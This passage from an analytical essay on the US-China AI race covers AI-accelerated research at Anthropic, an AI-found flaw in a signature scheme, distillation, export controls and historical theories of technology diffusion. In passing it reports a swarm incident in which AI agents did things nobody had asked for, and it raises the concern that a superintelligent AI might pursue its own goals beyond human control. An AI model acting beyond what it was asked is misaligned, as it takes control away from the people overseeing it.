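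But AI can speed up research without doing all of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR found scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

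METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, which fits Epoch's result. The models speed up the work, but people still choose its direction.

However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. A company that believed in the frontier race would make these redactions, but they mean that outsiders have to take METR's judgment on trust.

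In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tries to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to account for all of the acceleration. For example, if the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress has to triple for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a speed-up of two to three times.

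Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

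If better models now speed up the researchers further, the process could compound, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a tenfold increase in effective labour has only doubled the pace, and another doubling would take another large multiple. Whether AI can supply it depends on bottlenecks, and Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious ones for the coming year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

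Reports of very fast coding can overstate how much AI speeds up research. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half on work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding only doubles their output. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter described a similar bottleneck in product development. Their team could test more ideas, but "we find good ones about as often as before".

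Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that the automation of AI research has begun but is far from complete. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put none of the three GPT-5.6 models at the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. Yet The Decoder reported that one of them, Sol, had post-trained a smaller model in the same family after being given a rather vague prompt. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best model scored 65 percent on average on Epoch staff's own work, including planning research projects. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

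Forecasters who follow this closely have tended to guess too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Later in November, METR tested public models on skills relevant to AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that these skills were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

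There is now real evidence that AI speeds up AI research, at least at one company. There is much less evidence that this will widen a national lead. If A starts six months ahead and its pace doubles once, its lead after a year will equal 18 months of progress at the old pace if B never speeds up, or 12 months if B's pace also doubles six months later. METR studied an American company, and its estimate doesn't measure how much Chinese laboratories are gaining from their own models or from American ones.

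### Capabilities that pay off at once

A narrower argument for coming first rests on capabilities that need almost no adoption, such as finding weaknesses in codes. It doesn't require superintelligence, or even faster progress.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer verify who sent a message or software update and that nobody has altered it. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University had designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers (Leiden University, 2026, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*). HAWK had reached the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the American standards agency. The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found mathematical flaws in two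 cryptographic algorithms*).

The attack cut HAWK's key strength in half. Key strength measures how many times the work of breaking a code doubles, so halving it reduces the work to its square root. For example, a job of a trillion steps would become a job of about a million. HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the hardest problem an attacker has to solve, and they withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the announcement (The Hacker News, 2026).

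Suppose instead that HAWK had been protecting software updates around the world, and that an intelligence agency had found the flaw and kept quiet. If the flaw allowed a practical attack, the agency could have forged signatures and passed off spyware as legitimate updates. It would have needed only the model, some computing time and a few specialists. Rivals would have remained exposed until they found the flaw themselves, and probably for some time afterwards, because replacing a signature scheme on millions of devices takes much longer than forging a signature. The agency could therefore have kept its advantage even after rivals had caught up at the AI frontier.

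But nobody gained this kind of power from the HAWK attack. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) stresses that neither HAWK's weakness nor a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher, affected any system in use. In November, Anthropic's unreleased models found a theoretical quantum attack on two newer encryption standards, but *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind them. A leader with good intentions can also use an early discovery for defence, as Anthropic did when it published HAWK's flaw before anyone relied on the scheme.

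This argument supports a smaller conclusion than the one about superintelligence. A secret flaw in a widely used code could be very valuable to a spy agency, or to an army at the start of a war. It would not by itself give a country control over its rivals' economies or nuclear weapons, and it would lose its value once the rivals repaired their systems.

### Would a lead bring dominance?

One objection is that the United States couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union even when it alone had atomic bombs. It tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. That four-year lead was eight times as long as the six-month lead in the table. During those years, communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, though the American monopoly may well have deterred worse.

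People who put the frontier first can reply that the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looks. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and having them did not make its scientists several times better at inventing new weapons. Superintelligence might make them that much better, and might also disable an enemy's forces without killing millions of people. Bostrom discussed the nuclear case and suggested that a government might hold back from using an advantage because of moral scruples, public opinion or doubt about whether it would work, while an AI pursuing its own goals might not hold back.

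The point about faster invention is good because AI could help design its successors, which a nuclear bomb cannot do. The point about restraint is less useful to someone who wants the United States to race, because an American government with superintelligence would still be constrained by voters and its own scruples. It would also have to trust an untested system against an enemy with nuclear weapons, which is why Graylin objects to acting on a short lead.

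Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, challenges the link between models and power more directly in *The Race to What?* (2026). He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics should suddenly matter so little. A country that uses a better model to design a better drone still has to manufacture that drone in large numbers.

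One answer is that superintelligence would eventually run the factories too, and Aschenbrenner expected robots to follow soon after the research breakthroughs. But mines, power stations and chip plants take years to build, and China already installs more industrial robots than the United States. If China is only six months behind, it will have similar models long before the new American factories are running. To dominate through industry, the United States would therefore need a lead of years or a way to stop China from catching up. With a shorter lead, it would have to rely on software, mainly to attack networks, and would still have to prevent retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building up domestic production of drones and chips, so they evidently do not expect models alone to be decisive.

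Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all these other factors. The more decisive the technology, the more dangerous it is to build it before anyone can reliably control it. This is a serious problem for the frontier-first argument because it applies exactly when being first would bring the greatest benefit. The swarm incident that alarmed Amodei caused little damage, but the agents involved did things nobody had asked for, even though they were much less capable than a superintelligence.

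Aschenbrenner replies that a large lead is the best protection. A laboratory two years ahead can stop for several months to fix a problem without losing its lead, while one two months ahead cannot. This is a reason to want a lead, but only if the laboratory is willing to give up part of it. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability, and thinks coordination could provide this without the United States losing its lead.

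Without such coordination, American laboratories could slow down only briefly. If Wang's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead is right, they could slow down by at most that much in total before Chinese laboratories caught up, unless China slowed down too or chip shortages held it back. Recursive self-improvement does not change this limit if Chinese laboratories go through the same acceleration a few months later. But models could change more during those months, so the laboratories would have to do more safety work in the same time.

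## How quickly can a rival copy a frontier model?

The best Chinese open-weight models have recently taken about two to four months to match the best public American models on general tests, and about four to seven months to match them in cyberattack skills. Analysts' estimates of the gap range from a few weeks to most of a year, largely because they use different tests.

How a follower catches up matters as well as how long it takes. A country that can only copy finished models has to start again whenever the leader releases a better one. If it learns to make such models, it can keep up by itself and might get ahead.

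### Five ways to catch up

The fastest way to copy a model is to steal its weights, which are numbers stored in a file. Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte each, they would fit on a single large hard drive. A rival that stole a closed American model of that size would have all its abilities immediately, if it had enough chips to run the model. But the weights don't include the training data, the training code or records of failed experiments, so the rival could adapt the model but would struggle to train its successor.

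Graylin thinks software is almost impossible to secure. He mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, and an accidental leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Neither incident amounts to stolen weights. A person with access to Mythos can use it without having a copy, and Claude Code sends requests to Anthropic's models but does not contain them.

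A follower can distill a stronger model by questioning it as any other customer would, without breaking into the developer's systems. Besides the answers, it will want the model's reasoning before each answer, which companies often hide. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

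If those exchanges averaged 2,000 words, Moonshot would have collected 46 billion words. Laboratories train base models on trillions of words, so a distiller still has to build a good model of its own first. It can then use distillation to cheaply teach that model particular skills, such as writing code.

Published methods, new staff and cheaper training help a follower build its own next model. Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with their major releases, and Graylin expects American developers to adopt most of their advances quickly. American and Chinese developers already copy each other. Graylin writes that the American company Cursor claimed to have trained its own advanced coding model when it had in fact adapted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

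K2.5 also shows that a follower can train a similar model with much less computation. Epoch AI gives it 148 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier, has 150. Epoch estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Better algorithms probably explain some of the difference, and distillation may explain some too.

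| Route | What the follower gets | Does it help build the next model? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The finished model, at once | A little: the thief can adapt it or use it for research |
| Distillation | Many of a finished model's skills | Partly: it improves a model the follower already has |
| Published methods | Techniques | Yes, if the follower has the skill and chips to apply them |
| Hiring | Knowledge that nobody has written down | Yes |
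| Cheaper training | More capability from the same chips | Yes |

### What slows a follower down

All five routes need compute, though a thief needs it only to run the model. A follower that trains its own models also needs chips for experiments before the final training run.

Papers leave out much of what a laboratory knows, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue a failing training run. In Epoch's test of automated research, newer AI models that had probably seen the published method still could not match its result. Human engineers may do better, but they also have to turn a written description into a working system. The most direct way for a rival to fill this gap is to hire people who have done the work before. Graylin writes that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, which gives Chinese companies many people to recruit. American laboratories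 can use their higher revenue to hire from the same group.

Data could become a bigger obstacle to copying. Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A laboratory with few customers would have little such feedback and could not get the leader's from published research papers.

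Secrecy works best against distillation, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query. But a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue from selling it. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to sell access while making their models harder to copy, and one person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that these safeguards had slowed its work. According to Constantin's account of the Reuters report, Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Safeguards at two companies are much less useful if a third sells a model that is nearly as strong without them.

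### How Moonshot caught up

People have explained Kimi K3's performance in three ways. Moonshot said that it came mainly from original changes to the model's architecture. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming 佘宗明, 2026) lists several, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) and a different form of attention (the mechanism that relates words to one another). American laboratories stressed distillation. The Information reported that Nvidia chips in overseas data centres had been decisive for K3's development, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

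These explanations are compatible. A better architecture gets more out of each chip, but Moonshot still needed a lot of chips, and answers from Claude could have improved the result.

She Zongming argues that Chinese models don't owe everything to distillation, because the next version, K3.1 Pro, improved in October after American laboratories had tightened their defences. This is a good argument that distillation isn't the only source of progress, but it cannot settle how much distillation contributed, since Moonshot could have kept using answers it had collected earlier.

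Estimates of how close K3 came also differ. Shen reports that analysts think it could narrow the American lead to weeks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes K3 as a rival to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that K3 was 95 days behind on a broader index when its weights came out. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. This suggests that K3 was about level with the best public model of the spring, though it matched newer ones on some tests.

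Axios also contrasts K3 with Amodei's statement ten weeks earlier that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3's scores on general benchmarks don't refute this, because a model can be close to the frontier in coding but well behind it in planning a cyberattack.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Raschka, who writes about language models, counts the days between a public closed model first reaching a given score and the release of the weights of an open-weight model with that score or lower. He uses scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. His estimate of about three months instead counts to 3 December, when the lag was 93 days. Counted this way, the lag grows by a day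 every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

The lag also depends on the starting date. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was selling access to the model on 23 October, and counting from then gives a lag of only 52 days. Willison also reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

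Epoch found a somewhat longer gap on its own index, averaging four months from January to May 2026. Small differences in score can mean large differences in time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, below a Google model released five months earlier, but its margin of error ran from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end would put it behind GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and the high end would put it ahead of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of this uncertainty affects all models alike and so matters less when comparing them, but the four-month estimate is still rough.

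Public benchmarks probably understate how far followers lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. Lambert also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai's summary of his post.

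Old benchmarks can also hide the leader's advantage, because once it gets nearly everything right, followers can match its score while remaining behind on harder work. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* deals with changes in difficulty by setting each period's best score to 100 and measuring other models against it.

The longer cyber estimates come from tests of a narrower skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on the short tasks as closed models four months older. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as a model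 almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer network tests.

By October, Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that it matched the score the best closed models had reached on Epoch's cyber index six to seven months earlier. The index combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which require a model to build an *exploit*, a working attack on a known or newly found flaw (jc-aiwiki, 2026, summarising Epoch's research). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on that index. A jump like that by the leader can leave followers further behind even if they are improving as fast as before.

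A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits by itself. A lead of a few months can still be useful, though. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and restricted it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

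Graylin's essay for the Asia Society makes the boldest claim about the trend, that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has shrunk from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. He gives no tests, dates or method for either figure. The current figure is plausible on general benchmarks, but the earlier one is hard to assess. Raschka's figures show no steady decline: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for K3. But Llama came from Meta, an American company, so the Chinese gap in 2024 may have been longer than 71 days.

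| Source | Estimated gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin | 2–3 months, down from 12–14 | American and Chinese frontier models; no method given |
| Raschka | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, one general index |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, another general index |
| AISI | 4–7 months, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber tasks |
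| Barry | 6–7 months, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cyber index |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | Open-weight and closed models, 17 benchmarks |

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and Amazon publishes the weights of its Ergo model, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier.

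They also leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready, the real gap in what the two could build would be two months longer than the public one. The private gap is the one that matters for recursive self-improvement, because a laboratory can use its best model for research before releasing it. Only the models on sale matter to a hospital or factory choosing software.

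### Can export controls keep copying hard?

American export controls are the main attempt to lengthen the gap. Supporters argue that compute is the ingredient China finds hardest to replace. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee in June, Feith (2026) said that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

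Huawei also makes fewer chips, which widens the gap. Feith cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about one to two percent as much computing capacity. He attributed some of Huawei's weakness to export controls, particularly the agreement with the Netherlands that has kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019.

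China's models are only a few months behind even though it has much less compute, and Lambert finds it surprising that the leading closed models have not pulled further ahead. One reason is that Chinese companies can use more chips than Huawei makes. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, though the range ran from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and for some months a gap in the rules apparently let their foreign subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Efficient training and distillation also helped them do more with the compute they had.

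Graylin takes the narrowing gap as evidence that denying China compute does not work. But the controls he is judging had large loopholes, so we can infer little from their record about what tighter controls would do. Feith cites Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages and the serious risks smugglers take as evidence that the controls are working. These show that chips are scarce in China, but not that scarcity has kept Chinese models far from the frontier.

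A better test began on 19 November 2026, when a US rule on remote access took effect. Cornelißen writes that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre outside the United States if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s or 330 newer B200s. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 750 of them would take over seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5, and K3 is a much larger model. A data centre that stays under the threshold can therefore support experiments and modest services but is of little use for training a frontier model on a competitive schedule.

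Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute abroad. It expected the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost that access entirely, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its next major model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. If K4 would have been three months behind the frontier in January, the same model released in July would be nine months behind. The actual lag would probably be smaller, since Moonshot's researchers would keep improving the model while they waited for chips.

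This is a forecast from unnamed sources about a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, and other Chinese laboratories depend less on foreign data centres. Z.ai had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, which one source partly blamed on safeguards against distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

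### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Critics of export controls usually argue that they guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. More sales pay for better chips, and software written for Chinese chips makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Graylin writes that DeepSeek and Z.ai are already adapting models to domestic chips, which he places one to two generations behind the best Western ones. In the long run, he expects China to sell complete systems abroad and the United States to lose its current leverage.

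Constantin reports that Z.ai has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, and that Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers now that renting abroad has become harder.

Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so Beijing would pursue self-reliance in chips anyway. Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip supports him. After Washington allowed sales, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying, and by April 2026 none of the chips had reached China. Beijing clearly wants domestic substitutes for its own reasons, since it restricted purchases that Washington had allowed.

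But Feith's examples show only that China does not need American controls to build an industry. Controls can still speed up the effort. His stronger point is that Huawei may have all the customers it wants and still be unable to make enough good chips without advanced machines. Controls on chipmaking equipment therefore matter more to this dispute than controls on finished chips, and Feith complains that American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers still sell China a great deal of this equipment.

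The disagreement is partly about timing. Controls reduce China's access to compute now, while any boost to its chip industry will take years to appear. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 can reasonably accept a stronger Huawei in 2035, but anyone who expects a long contest over whose technology the world uses has much more reason to worry about it. Even Graylin accepts that some controls could gain time in a direct conflict.

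### Chips limit use as well as training

Running a model for millions of people can take as much compute as training it. A hypothetical service with 100 million users might process 20,000 tokens a day for each of them. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) If the model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, it needs about 100 billion operations per token, or 2 × 10²³ a day for the whole service. In 29 days, the service would use as much compute as Epoch estimates it took to train Kimi K2.5.

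*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot had caught up closely enough to attract customers but could not serve them all. By limiting computing capacity, chip controls can therefore lengthen China's adoption lag as well as the American frontier lead.

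Cheaper models ease the chip shortage. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculates a cost of $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute because companies choose their own profit margins, but a difference that large suggests that V4-Pro needs far fewer chips for the same work.

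Publishing the weights helps too, because other organisations can then run the model on their own hardware. The November rule concerns computing power supplied to Chinese companies, so a German manufacturer can still run K3 on Nvidia chips for its own purposes. A Chinese manufacturer has to find chips in China or compete for a limited supply abroad. Such controls slow AI use inside China more than they slow the spread of Chinese models elsewhere.

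Export controls can affect training and use differently, depending on which chips they cover. Washington blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Feith notes that the H20's fast memory makes it useful for running AI on a large scale, even though Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market to comply with the controls. Selling China such chips while withholding the best ones for training would help Chinese adoption more than frontier research. It could still help research, because a laboratory that can serve its customers with H20s can reserve its better chips for training the next model.

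## What do earlier industrial revolutions show?

The United States currently leads at the frontier by a few months. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread widely, and some countries adopted them many years before others. If AI spreads at a similar pace, differences in adoption will matter far more than the frontier lead. Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest historical case for this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which compares two theories of how new technology makes countries powerful.

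### Two theories

According to *leading-sector theory*, power goes to the country that monopolises innovation in new, fast-growing industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary, in which great powers become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The country that creates a new industry is at first the only one able to make its products, so it earns monopoly profits and grows faster than its rivals. A government that believes this will pay for advanced research, train brilliant inventors and try to stop their discoveries from leaking abroad.

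Ding's *diffusion theory* says that power goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. A hypothetical example shows why breadth might matter more than a large gain in one industry. If an industry that produces 3 percent of a country's output doubles its productivity, the economy gains about 3 percent. If a technology raises productivity by only 10 percent, but in industries that produce 80 percent of output, the economy gains 8 percent.

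To spread a technology this widely, a country needs what Ding calls *skill infrastructure*, the education and training that give many people the relevant engineering skills. Firms such as breweries and printing works need people who can work out how to use a new machine there, and a few geniuses cannot do that for every firm. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he adds that training systems help a technology's developers and the industries using it share information with each other.

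Ding tests the theories on three industrial revolutions.

| Case | Leading-sector theory predicts | Diffusion theory predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, about 1780–1840 | Britain leads because it dominates innovation in cotton textiles | Britain leads because machinery spreads through many industries | Britain led |
| Germany and the United States, about 1870–1914 | Germany gains most, through its lead in chemicals | The United States gains most, because machine tools spread through its factories | The United States overtook Britain |
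| Japan and the United States, about 1960–2000 | Japan overtakes the United States, through electronics and semiconductors | The United States stays ahead, because it computerises more widely | The United States stayed ahead |

### Britain and mechanisation

Ding argues that Britain owed its lead in the first industrial revolution to the slow spread of ironworking and machine-making across the economy, rather than to cotton, the spectacular new industry of the time. In Schneider's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview recorded in 2023, Ding says that economic historians now put less weight on inventors such as James Watt and more on the technical literacy of ordinary British mechanics.

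France had excellent engineers at the top but did not spread technical knowledge as widely as Britain did. According to Sharma and Goswami (2025), in *Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions*, British mechanics had a flexible apprenticeship system and better access to technical publications. The mechanics could also attend evening lectures at mechanics' institutes.

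This case fits Ding's theory but does little to rule out the other. Britain dominated cotton and also mechanised widely, so both theories predict that it would lead. The two explanations are also hard to separate because cotton mills were among the biggest users of the new machines.

### American machine tools and German chemicals

Germany had the better chemists in the late nineteenth century and exported the most advanced chemicals, which is why some political scientists treat it as the main challenger to Britain. But the United States became the most productive economy.

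Ding attributes this to interchangeable manufacturing. A craftsman making a gun by hand files each part until it fits that gun. With specialised machine tools, a factory can cut parts so precisely that any trigger fits any gun of the same model. Workers can then assemble guns quickly, and owners can replace broken parts. American manufacturers applied the same methods to sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Universities funded by government land grants taught practical mechanical engineering across the country, so firms far from the elite universities could hire people who understood the machines.

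Sharma and Goswami report that between 1870 and 1913 output grew 5.3-fold in the United States and 2.2-fold in Britain. Much of this came from population growth, which was about 2.4-fold in the United States and 1.5-fold in Britain. Output per person therefore rose roughly 2.2-fold in the United States and 1.5-fold in Britain, a much smaller gap than in total output.

They also credit electricity, noting that by 1912 the United States generated twice as much per person as Germany and five times as much as Britain. But electricity is unlikely to explain how the United States overtook Britain in output per person, because that had happened by 1900, when few American factories ran on electricity. Ding's emphasis on machine tools fits the timing better.

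A defender of leading-sector theory could reasonably reply that Ding's candidates for leading sectors and for general-purpose technologies largely overlap in this period. The leading sectors are steel, electrical equipment, chemicals and cars, while the general-purpose technologies include electrification, the internal combustion engine and the use of chemical processes across industry. By 1914 the United States led the world in making steel and cars, which leading-sector theory could count as a success. The country also had abundant minerals and a huge home market. The case is better evidence that Germany's scientific strength was not enough than that American training was decisive.

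### Japan's electronics and American computers

Japan is the best test because the theories predict different winners in its case. In the 1980s Japanese companies gained large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Henry Kissinger warned in the Washington Post that Japan would eventually turn its economic strength into military power. In a poll late in the decade, more Americans saw Japan as a threat to national security than saw the Soviet Union as one.

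Japan's productivity growth then stalled. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1983 to 1991 but by only 0.2 percent a year in the 1990s.

Ding told China Leadership Monitor that Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with their American counterparts in productivity growth, while those that used it heavily fell far behind. He attributes the gap partly to Japan's shortage of software engineers. Japan built centres of excellence at certain universities, while American universities had more freedom to create computer science courses and the United States attracted many foreign students and engineers.

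Japan's slump had other causes, and Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy mattered. But bad economic policy alone does not explain why computer makers did so much better than computer users. Part of the answer may be that electronics companies could sell abroad when demand at home was weak.

Sharma and Goswami suggest that Ding dismissed foreign threats too quickly as an explanation. Ding argues that the United States and Japan both faced threats, so threats cannot explain the difference between them. Sharma and Goswami reply that the United States was in a worldwide struggle with the Soviet Union, while Japan's worries were regional. Their criticism is fair, since Cold War military spending paid for much early American computing. But the Soviet threat does less to explain why American shops and banks made such good use of computers in the late 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

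### The Soviet Union and a wider test

The Soviet Union was good at inventing new technology but bad at spreading it. Ding uses it as a case study in a 2023 paper on "diffusion deficits", which he summarises in *Research*, a list of his publications. The country looked strong by the usual measures, such as research spending and the number of scientists with doctorates, and in 1957 it put the first satellite into orbit. But its planned economy was poor at moving new technology from the laboratory into ordinary factories, as the CIA had recognised by 1969. A factory manager with a production target to meet had little reason to stop the line and install a new machine, and no competitor would take his customers if he kept the old one.

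The Soviet case supports Ding's claim that inventing and spreading technology are different abilities. It gives weaker support to his emphasis on training, because the Soviet Union trained enormous numbers of engineers but lacked firms with a reason to use them. Ding himself blames the absence of decentralised, market-based institutions.

Ding's case studies cover only three industrial revolutions and one planned economy, so he also ran a statistical test on a wider group of advanced and emerging economies between 1995 and 2020. He found that countries with broader training in software engineering tended to computerise more. Unlike the case studies, this test does not rely on a few famous rivalries. But it covers only the first half of his theory, that training leads to adoption, and not the second half, that adoption makes a country a leading power. Something else, such as flexible institutions,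 might also produce both good training and rapid adoption.

### Electricity's forty-year delay

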